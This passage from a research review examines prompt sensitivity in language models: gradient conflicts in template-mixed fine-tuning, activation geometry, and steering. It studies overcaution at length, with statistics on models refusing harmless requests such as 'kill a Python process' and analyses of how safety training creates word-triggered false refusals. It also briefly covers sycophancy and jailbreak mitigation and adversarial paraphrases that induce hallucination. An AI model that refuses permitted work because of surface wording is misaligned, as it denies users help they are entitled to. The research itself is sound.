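Sadrieh then investigated why mixing templates doesn't make answers steadier. At each training step, a gradient gives the direction and amount to change each weight. Standard training averages the gradients from all the examples in a batch, but Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each template on the same examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. These conflicts were most common in the early layers.

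At least two of the five templates gave gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, well below the 94% expected if the directions were random. The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they mostly pointed in similar directions.

Still, resolving the conflicts helped. Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES drops the smallest 20% of entries in each template's gradient. For each model parameter, it then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude across templates and averages only the gradients with that sign. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random. On the two small models, both had roughly half the per-question variance of the other methods. Accuracy fell somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B but not on Qwen3 0.6B.

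The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which was used only on those two, because its updates may not share a common set of coordinates in which to compare directions. But model size and training method changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The larger models also had less variance to remove. Their best results were below 0.03, while the small models got down to only about 0.06 even with gradient merging.

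A more consistent model can also be consistently wrong. Sadrieh inspected six questions on which the mixed-template version of Llama 3.2 1B had been especially unstable. On four of them, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template, but at least one of those four answers was wrong.

Some of the variance may also come from the form of the answers, because the main measure, Rouge-L, counts shared words. When Sadrieh had the models rank a fixed list of answers, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank on every model, and on Qwen3 8B most methods became statistically indistinguishable. Sadrieh prefers Rouge-L because users get written answers, not rankings.

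These experiments compare tuning methods with each other but include no scores from the untuned base models, so they can't show whether any method made a model less sensitive than it was before tuning. They do show that the wording of the training data matters. On Qwen3 8B, changing the single template used for training moved the model's average score by as much as 8.4 points.

### Preference training

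Direct evidence about preference training alone appears to be missing. The released chat models combine it with supervised fine-tuning, Choi studied only supervised fine-tuning, and Sadrieh lists the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation. Chatterjee and colleagues ran DPO on all 525 of their tuned models, but the result they highlight is about performance, which stayed higher for models that had started with the better loss weights.

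*Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in their fine-tuning data, gives indirect evidence about prompt sensitivity. It follows these habits through the training stages of Tülu 3, an open model family whose developers released copies after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, and generally did not remove them. If a model has learned to respond to a particular phrase during supervised fine-tuning, preference training may not remove that habit.

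*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for the lack of a pattern. It examines how a model's use of a passage in its prompt depends on features of the passage, such as how many words it shares with the question. In one test, supervised fine-tuning created the same dependence in all four models. DPO sometimes reduced it, but in Llama 3.1 8B it strengthened the dependence on shared words. The direction of DPO's effect broadly followed its training data. If the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones on a feature, the model tended to shift the same way. The last round of reinforcement learning mostly kept that direction.

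If prompt wording works the same way, DPO's effect on sensitivity would depend on whether the preferred and rejected answers in the data happened to go with different phrasings. This is a guess, because features of a passage are not rewordings of an instruction. Researchers could test it on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which both have public copies from before and after DPO. They could give each copy the same ten paraphrases, as Choi did, and compare the standard deviations.

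## Safety training and refusals set off by particular words

Safety training usually shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests contain words like "kill" and "steal" as well as ordinary phrases like "can you help me", and the examples don't show which part of a request justified the refusal. A model that learns to react to the words will refuse harmless requests that contain them, and it may answer the same requests when they are phrased differently.

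### False-refusal test sets

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to gut a fish. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so the paper also includes 200 unsafe questions made by small edits to the safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

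Llama 2 70B, running with the system prompt that Meta originally recommended, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It treated the question about coke as a request for drugs. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning oversensitivity to certain words. Without the system prompt, Llama 2's full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. Adding a cautionary system prompt to Mistral 7B raised its full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%.

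Current models rarely fail XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six models on public test sets in August 2026 and counted a response as a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Test set | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
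|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| OKTest | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| PHTest | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |

The models with low scores in the first rows still refuse many requests in the last two sets, so false refusals have not gone away. XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on similar questions.

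On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Retraining the model would not change those blocks. Jordan also found that searching replies for refusal phrases, a common way to score these tests, can overcount or undercount refusals. Over all the prompts in the study, including harmful ones, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0%, while the judges found 11.5%.

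### One harmless request in several wordings

These sets contain each request in one wording, so they measure how often a model refuses but not whether it would have answered a paraphrase. A test of paraphrases also needs a baseline for how often a model switches between refusing and answering by chance. Jordan sent each model the prompts it had refused, apart from those in the harmful sets, four more times unchanged. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of these prompts received both refusals and answers. These figures are rough, and GPT-5.6 sol's share ranged from 1% to 29% depending on how Jordan treated replies on which the judges disagreed.

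Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) come closest to the test needed in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*. They took 2,000 prompts from existing false-refusal sets, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept those that passed automatic checks. They then ran nine models on the roughly 10,700 resulting prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B, with GPT-4o mini at 3.8% and OpenAI's o3 at 8.2%.

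Anonto and colleagues do not report a flip rate, and the refusal rate gives little indication of it. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts. These could be about 83 requests that it refused in all six versions, which would make it perfectly consistent. They could also be 499 different requests, a quarter of the total, each refused in only one version.

Their own measure compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered. It scores how much each pair differs in its tokens, in the probabilities the model gives those tokens, and in how predictable each text is to the model. On this measure, refusals of low-risk paraphrases contradict nearby answers most often. I doubt the score shows this, because the answered prompts need not be paraphrases of the refused one. The score also rises as the prompts become less alike, which is when a different response is easiest to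 justify.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) wrote nine versions of the instructions for three labelling tasks, combining three phrasings with three rules for the form of the reply. They also told 16 open models to answer as people of various races, religions, genders and disabilities. Open-ended instructions drew more refusals than instructions to reply only with a label. The persona had a large effect on some models. Gemma 2 9B, for example, refused to rate how offensive a text was 13.2% of the time with a persona and 0.03% without one.

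False refusals did not fall steadily with newer models. When prompted with personas, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests to rate offensiveness and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%, but the rate rose from 0.2% for the first Gemma 7B to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases and counted replies such as "I am an AI and don't have personal opinions", which may have little to do with safety training.

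### How harmless phrases become triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced false refusals to particular training examples. One harmful request in the paper asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Making a video and asking for help are both harmless, but the training pairs them with a refusal. The paper defines a refusal trigger as whatever remains of a harmful training request once the parts that directly express harmful intent are removed.

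To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and write a harmless version that kept them. They then sent GPT-4o the new version, and if it refused, they repeated the process. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three distances from the original. The first rewrite kept every element and changed only the words, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop any number.

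Next, they fine-tuned models with the objective

loss = α · (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests with helpful answers)

where α sets how much weight refusing gets. With α = 1, the models refused nearly all the triggers, which could just mean that they had learned to refuse everything. The results for α = 0.2 are more useful. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything before this training, and Llama 2 was Meta's chat model, trained with a variant of the method.

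| Harmless requests refused | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The first two rows contain the four scores needed to calculate added sensitivity. For Llama 3, the gap between the two wordings was 0.4 percentage points before safety training and 0.8 after, an increase of about one request in 250. For Llama 2, the gap shrank from 5.6 points to 0.8. Safety training therefore caused many false refusals without making the average refusal rate depend more on wording. The refusals seem to depend on the subject of the request, since they persist when the words change and become less common as less of the content remains.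 Xue and colleagues don't report how many individual requests switched between refusal and compliance.

If triggers cause the refusals, training the model to answer harmless prompts built from them should help. The usual remedy is to add general harmless examples to the training data, in this case about 22,000 from the instruction dataset Alpaca. Xue and colleagues instead used 248 examples built from the triggers. These are their results for Llama 3.

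| | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless versions of harmful requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School arithmetic refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
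| Harmful requests answered, average of three sets | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The trigger examples removed many of the false refusals but made the model slightly less safe. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but in every row for this model, refusals are above that level. Triggers also seem unlikely to explain why a model refuses 96% of school arithmetic questions, which have little in common with requests about filing cabinets. That looks more like a broad tendency to refuse, so the general examples may be a weak baseline.

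A second comparison tests the explanation more directly. When the harmless examples were built from the more distant rewrites, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, while the share of harmful requests answered on one test set fell from 8% to about 4%. This suggests that the harmless examples have to stay close to the harmful ones. But each condition has only one reported result, and the scoring relies on refusal phrases, a method Jordan found unreliable.

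*Safety for Whom?* (2026) supports the same remedy with a different design. Both prompts in each training pair concern the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion. Adding these pairs sharply reduced false refusals on similar prompts that were not in the training data.

False refusals may not be inevitable, though. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied some of the weights of a safety-trained model into the version without that training. Of the requests that only the safety-trained model had refused, the resulting model refused 19 of 30 harmful ones and 11 of 30 harmless ones. With a second pair of models, the copied weights restored 21 of 30 refusals of harmful requests and none of the false refusals, but there were only five harmless prompts.

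### The opening sentence of a refusal

The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits each refusal into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the responses to the harmful requests. A judge model scored the results.

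| Training responses to harmful requests | XSTest safe questions answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Same, Mistral 7B | Harmful requests answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Same, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

The Llama model trained on both the statement and the rationale refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained only on rationales gave instructions. The harmful requests in the table come from the set where dropping the statement increased compliance the most. On four sets of harder, adversarial requests, the two kinds of model complied about equally often.

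The problem may come more from repeating a fixed opening than from the refusal words in it. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the Llama model still answered only 44% of the safe questions, close to the 39% for the usual refusal statement. Replacing the fixed statement with 15 different ones raised the figure to 55%. A fixed opening may give the model an easy pattern to learn, in which a risky word leads to the opening and the opening leads to a refusal.

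To test whether the pattern attaches to particular words, they added the refusal statement only to training responses whose request contained one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They then tried 50 harmless questions for each word. For each of the five words, the model whose statement was tied to that word answered 4 to 18 percentage points fewer of its questions than models whose statement was tied to another word, a difference of only two to nine questions. The answer rate for "money" questions fell from 60% with rationales only to 36% when the statement was tied to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the statement was tied to any other word, so most of the drop was not specific to "money".

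Kim and Kim's models were trained on few examples and refused far more harmless questions than released models do, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the false refusal in commercial models comes from stock openings. Kim and Kim also did not test the same request in different wordings. The advantage they found for rationales persisted when they added existing methods that reduce false refusals while the model runs, including one based on steering.

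### When a reaction to wording is warranted

The way people word a request is evidence of what they want, and a model that ignored wording completely would miss it. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message. Most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant when a user asks for detailed instructions for making such gases. Anthropic also warns in the constitution against judging a request harmful because of "superficial features".

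The exercise can be used to sort rewordings by whether they would change who sends the message or what the answer would enable. If they would change either, a different response may be right. Asking for cola instead of coke changes neither, so a model that answers one and refuses the other has made a mistake. Some paraphrase tests mix the two kinds of rewording. One of Anonto and colleagues' rewriting methods deliberately softens or hardens keywords, and refusals were most common among the riskier-looking paraphrases (9.8%, compared with 3% to 6% in the other groups), as they should be if the model is reacting to evidence.

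Xue and colleagues' results are harder to defend this way. The second rewrite in the filing-cabinet example drops the word "legally", which if anything makes the request more suspicious, yet models refused rewrites of this kind less often. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled their training data.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, separate changes in intent from changes in wording. Each of their 115 sets contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. A good model should adjust its help across the first three and stay steady across the paraphrases. Many of the 20 models did neither reliably. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of the same task. The safety of answers to ambiguous requests often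 varied between paraphrases. Uppaal and colleagues measure whether an answer contains harmful help, so their results don't show how often a paraphrase sets off an unnecessary refusal.

Wording is also weak evidence of intent, since malicious and innocent users can both give the wrong impression. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI instead trains models on the safety of the answer. The training penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpfulness within those limits. GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than o3 on ambiguous requests and more helpful. In principle the method should also reduce sensitivity to wording, because a safe answer stays safe however the user asked. The comparison with o3 can't test this, because the two models differ in many other ways.

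## What rewording does inside the model, and what an intervention there changes

Rewording a prompt changes a model's answer by changing its activation vectors, which steering also edits. Part of steering's effect on prompt sensitivity therefore follows from simple vector arithmetic, and the rest depends on the layers after the edit.

### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu treat all the layers after a chosen one as a single function. It takes an activation vector h and gives log π, the log probability of one particular next token, usually the correct answer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀ be the gap between them. If the gap is small,

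Δ log π ≈ ∇log π(h₀) · Δh

The gradient ∇log π gives the rate at which the log probability changes as each entry of h increases. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, a linear approximation around h₀, so it becomes less accurate as h gets farther from h₀.

The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which gives

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇log π(h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

where double bars mean length. Suppose the vectors have only two entries and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), with a length of 0.5. For any gap of length 5, the bound is 2.5. The gap (3, −4) reaches it, which multiplies the token's probability by about 12. The gap (4, 3) is just as long but changes nothing, because its two effects cancel. So the bound limits how much rewording can matter, but the actual effect also depends on the direction of the gap.

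### Do equivalent prompts move apart?

Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the gap in 11 models of at most 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They used the twelve prompt templates from *ProSA* with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap on ARC-Challenge grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this, so the bound rose. The other models showed the same overall trend.

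For comparison, Liu and Chu trained the image classifier ResNet-101 and found that images of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models instead push equivalent prompts apart, and that this makes them sensitive to wording.

The measurements don't fully support this. The change in log probability between two prompts is the same number whichever layer the calculation starts from, so a bound on it that rises from layer to layer is getting looser, which doesn't mean that sensitivity is building up. A gap of 70 is also hard to interpret without the vectors' lengths. Liu and Chu rescaled the image model's vectors to length 1 but apparently not the language models'. If both vectors were 200 long, a gap of 70 would mean an angle of about 20 degrees, and if they were 50 long, nearly a right angle. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*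 (2026) notes that activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more. Several of the twelve templates also end in the same words, so their last-token vectors start out close and can be expected to separate as the model combines those words with the rest of the prompt.

A study would also have to compare the gap between equivalent prompts with the gap between prompts that ask for different things. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) reports that, in a simplified instruction-following setting, activations at the last input token cluster by task, and more so in higher layers. Instructions for the same task share a cluster even when they come from different distributions, and they form smaller clusters within it. The activations for two wordings could therefore move apart while those for different tasks move apart even more. Qin and colleagues, who studied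 interactions between words, also found activation distance too coarse to explain changes in answers.

The distances are more useful for comparing kinds of edit. Typos usually increased the distance most, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capitals, and then synonyms. This order agrees with the accuracy losses Romanou and colleagues measured. Moving the instructions to the front of the prompt increased the distance more than replacing one word, although one sentence in the appendix has this reversed, apparently by mistake. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, but each family has only two or three models.

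Liu and Chu also found that, in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. A logit is the raw score a token gets before the model converts scores into probabilities. A template that adds the same amount to every token's logit changes no probabilities, so this comparison may overstate how much templates affect answers.

### Copying one prompt's activations into another

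Liu and Chu removed the gap to test whether it causes the sensitivity. They ran one prompt, replaced its activation vector at a chosen layer with the vector from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers run as usual. This makes Δh zero at that layer. They then compared the log probability of the correct answer with its value in a normal run of the equivalent prompt.

In Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference between the prompts was 2.49 without copying, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying reduced it to 1.66 a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters, a factor of about 2. Copying reduced the difference at all three depths in all 11 models and on all four benchmarks, and reduced it more at deeper layers.

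The difference didn't fall to zero, probably because Liu and Chu copied only the vector at the last token. Later layers could still use the vectors at the other tokens, which were computed from the original wording. Copying the vectors at every token would have made the two runs identical from that layer on.

The result confirms that activations carry the effect of wording, but this was almost certain because the prompt can affect the answer only through them. The size of the reduction at each depth is more informative.

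Liu and Chu call this activation steering, but it differs from the steering that developers use for alignment, which adds the same precomputed vector for every prompt. Copying requires a second wording of the same request, and a user normally sends only one. If the developer had a better wording, they could run the model on that instead. Copying also isn't aimed at a particular behaviour, so when the second prompt leads to a wrong answer, copying makes the first one more likely to do the same.

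Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, met the same limitation. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and copied in the activations from the same questions without the hint. The model avoided following the hint 86% of the time when they copied at every layer, 65% when they copied at one layer, and 49% without copying. They describe removing such additions from arbitrary harmful prompts as impractical, so they trained the model to produce the clean activations itself. Their loss is

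average over layers and tokens of ‖h(prompt with hint) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h₀ comes from the model before training. They compare only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The method needs pairs of prompts during training but not afterwards.

This training reduced sycophancy about as well as training the model to give the same answers with and without the hint. But when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match answers, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart while sycophancy fell, so activations don't have to become more alike for behaviour to become steadier. In Sadrieh's experiments with contrastive training, the activations became more alike but the answers did not become steadier, which suggests that making activations more alike isn't enough either. The hints aren't strict rewordings, though.

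### How three edits change the gap

The derivation below is this report's own, not Liu and Chu's. It compares how three edits affect Δh at the edited layer, where h₀ and h₁ are again the vectors for two wordings.

The first edit adds the same steering vector to both:

(h₁ + αv) − (h₀ + αv) = h₁ − h₀ = Δh

Adding the same steering vector to the activations for two wordings of a prompt leaves the difference between them unchanged at any steering strength. If a system steers only when a detector classifies a request as risky, and the detector flags just one of the wordings, the difference changes by αv, the steering strength times the vector.

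The second edit removes a direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 along the direction to remove. Each h becomes h − (h·u)u, so the gap becomes Δh − (Δh·u)u. By Pythagoras,

‖new gap‖² = ‖Δh‖² − (Δh·u)²

The new gap can't be longer than the old one. Its length stays the same if the two wordings don't differ along u, and becomes zero if they differ only along u. For example, removing the first coordinate turns a gap of (3, 4), with length 5, into (0, 4), with length 4.

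The third edit is copying, which replaces h₀ with h₁ and leaves a gap of zero.

| Edit at one layer | Gap after the edit | Needs a second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to both | Unchanged | No |
| Remove a direction from both | Shorter or the same length | No |
| Copy one state into the other | Zero | Yes |

A shorter gap can still have a larger effect. Suppose the gradient is (1, −1) and the gap is (3, 3). The effects of the two coordinates cancel, so rewording doesn't change the log probability. If a developer removes the first coordinate, the gap shrinks from 4.2 to 3, but the remaining gap of (0, 3) changes the log probability by −3.

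In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested an edit close to the second kind on MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in layer 17 was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and nearly inactive for casual ones such as "Big heart?" When it was active, the model was more likely to answer no.

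Setting this feature to zero on every input reduced the flip rate on chest X-ray questions from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing random features had no effect. The edit didn't require a second wording of the question. The model also became slightly more responsive to the image, so the steadier answers didn't come from ignoring it. The edit subtracts the autoencoder's estimate of the feature, which can be larger than the vector's actual component in that direction, so the guarantee that the gap can't grow doesn't strictly apply.

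Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before the model processed it lowered the flip rate to 12.4%, and to 9.2% when combined with removing the feature. This standard form provides the reference wording that copying requires, but only for questions simple enough to fit it.

### What happens in later layers

The arithmetic for the three edits applies only at the edited layer. Later layers can enlarge or shrink the gap, and the edit changes how much they do so.

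Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the activation vector, and a normalisation step before each block rescales its input to a more standard size. *Chaos in reason* (2026) explains that attention and feed-forward blocks can expand a small difference between inputs, while normalisation contracts it. The activation vector carries the difference forward, so it can eventually grow. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the overall limit on this growth as a product of the factors by which these steps expand or contract the difference, none of which is guaranteed to stay below one. It leaves open whether the product usually grows or shrinks in trained models.

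Adding the same steering vector to the activations for two wordings leaves the gap between them unchanged, but normalisation can still change the gap's effect. For example, the invented vectors (10, 0) and (10, 1) are 1 apart and differ in direction by about 6 degrees. Adding (30, 0) to both gives (40, 0) and (40, 1), which are still 1 apart but differ in direction by less than 2 degrees. Adding (−9, 0) instead gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), which differ by 45 degrees. After normalisation, the next block receives a much smaller difference in the first case than it would without steering, and a much larger one in the second.

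The effect of a gap between two activation vectors can also depend on where they lie. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually moved a model's activations from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed within certain regions but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. These boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Adding the same vector to the activations of two wordings could move them from the middle of one region to opposite sides of a boundary.

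When two wordings lead to different answers, the difference may not be visible until late in the model. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that cause other models to answer factual questions wrongly. In a case study on Qwen2.5 3B, they turned the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Later layers increasingly favoured the correct answer when the model was given the original question, but shifted toward the wrong one when it was given the paraphrase. An edit in an early layer would act before this difference appeared.

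### Why a weak push can cause more flips

Steering could change how often rewording flips a model's answer even if it had no effect on how much rewording shifts the model's logits. In a simple invented example, a model chooses between "yes" and "no", and its margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The model answers yes when the margin is positive. Each rewording shifts the margin by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

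If the margin is normally 4, about 3 in 100,000 rewordings change the answer, because that takes a shift of more than four standard deviations. If the margin is 0.5, about 31% do. A developer who wants the model to say no might use a steering vector that lowers every margin by 8 at full strength.

| Amount subtracted by steering | Usual margin | Rewordings that give the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
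| 0 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 4 (half strength) | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | −2 | 2.3% |
| 8 (full strength) | −4 | 0.003% |

The noise is the same in every row, but steering at about half strength makes the model extremely sensitive to wording. At full strength, the model is as stable as it was before steering, but gives the opposite answer. A researcher who tested only one of these strengths could therefore find a large increase in sensitivity or none, depending on which one they chose.

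The average over many questions can hide this. Suppose half the questions start with a margin of 4 and half with 0.5, and steering subtracts 3.5 from all of them. The first group falls to 0.5 and becomes unstable, while the second falls to −3 and becomes stable. The overall flip rate is about 15% both before and after steering, but different questions flip.

The example assumes that steering shifts the margin in proportion to its strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this relationship for a simplified model, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the strength before rescaling. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that in a real model, the margin started at 1.25 and changed by about 0.41 per unit of strength when the strength was near zero, so a strength of about −3 would have brought the margin to zero. The relationship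 flattened at larger strengths, with shifts at 200 and −200 only about 60% and 70% of what that slope predicts. The steering direction also came from the model's output weights for the two answers, which makes a nearly linear effect likely. A direction derived from activations for pleasure and pain had a smaller effect.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) supports the link between margins and flips. It tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on French questions with apostrophes and accents removed or typos added. The heavier edits lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. Among the questions each model had originally answered correctly, flips to a wrong answer were concentrated in the quarter with the smallest difference in probability between the top two answers.

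*One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports a similar pattern when the order of the options changes. The gap between the two leading options under the original order predicted which questions would flip under other orders, with a median AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen question that flips has a smaller gap than one that doesn't, so 0.5 means no predictive value.) Accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because even among questions that a model got wrong in every order, the gap helped separate those whose answer changed from those whose answer stayed the same.

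Real wording effects are less regular than the noise in the example. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which the model favoured yes by a margin of 8.75 when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but favoured no by 0.625 when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" The researchers chose the case because the answer flipped, so it doesn't show how common such shifts are, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 would essentially never produce a shift this large. The shift was also partly systematic. The feature that Sadanandan and Behzadan link to formal phrasing went from 0 to 268 between the two questions, and across their flip cases the change in this feature correlated with the shift in margin (r = 0.71).

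Like POSIX, Liu and Chu's measure can disagree with a flip rate. With two options, lowering the margin in favour of the correct answer from 4 to 3 changes that answer's log probability by only 0.03, while lowering it from −4 to −5 changes it by 0.99. A model steered firmly toward the wrong answer would therefore look much more sensitive by this measure, even if its answers hardly ever flipped. To tell whether steering makes the margin vary more or just moves it closer to zero, a researcher could record the margin under every wording, with and without steering. A larger standard deviation with steering would show that wording moves the model more, and an average closer to zero would show that the same movement causes more flips.

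### A direction linked to phrasing

In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in activations that separates prompts whose instructions a model will follow from those it won't. They paired five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks. They tested Llama 2 Chat at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 mini, and used a program to check whether each reply followed the instruction. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives one weight to each entry of the activation vector, to predict whether the model would follow the instruction from its activations before it wrote anything.

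The probe's AUC was 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks left out of its training, but 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, on types of instruction left out of its training. The probe's direction therefore represents particular kinds of instruction rather than instruction-following in general.

Heo and colleagues next added the direction to the last layer's activations. Success rates rose from 57% to 59% and from 61% to 65% in the two Llama models, from 58% to 64% in Mistral and from 71% to 74% in Phi-3, while random directions lowered them. These gains are small, and they trained the probe on the same prompts that they steered. They report slightly worse results with separate prompts for training and steering.

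Heo and colleagues changed 20 prompts in three ways to find out what the instruction-following direction represents. They replaced the task with one they considered more familiar to the model, made the instruction easier, or rephrased the whole prompt. They made five versions of each change, averaged their activations and subtracted those of the original prompt. In both Llama models, the difference from rephrasing pointed more closely along the instruction-following direction than the other two differences did. They conclude that the direction has more to do with phrasing than with difficulty, and that this helps explain why rewording a prompt can make a model follow it.

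The evidence is limited to 20 prompts with one type of instruction, forbidden keywords, and the probe didn't carry over between instruction types. Averaging five rephrasings keeps what they have in common, perhaps GPT-4's style of rewriting, and cancels much of what differs between them. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the size of the shift or whether the model's behaviour changed. In Heo and colleagues' example, rephrasing alters the task slightly. "Write a resume for software engineer" becomes a request to "write about software engineer resume", and a list of four keywords gains an "or".

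If the direction does track phrasing, some rewordings move a prompt toward failure and others toward success, while steering pushes every prompt the same way. Heo and colleagues steered in the last layer, so little computation remained after the edit to change the gap between two wordings of a prompt. Steering would then affect prompt sensitivity mostly by moving prompts closer to or further from the point where the model's behaviour changes. Heo and colleagues didn't compare rephrased prompts with and without steering, which would have tested this.

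## Whether steering still works when the prompt is reworded

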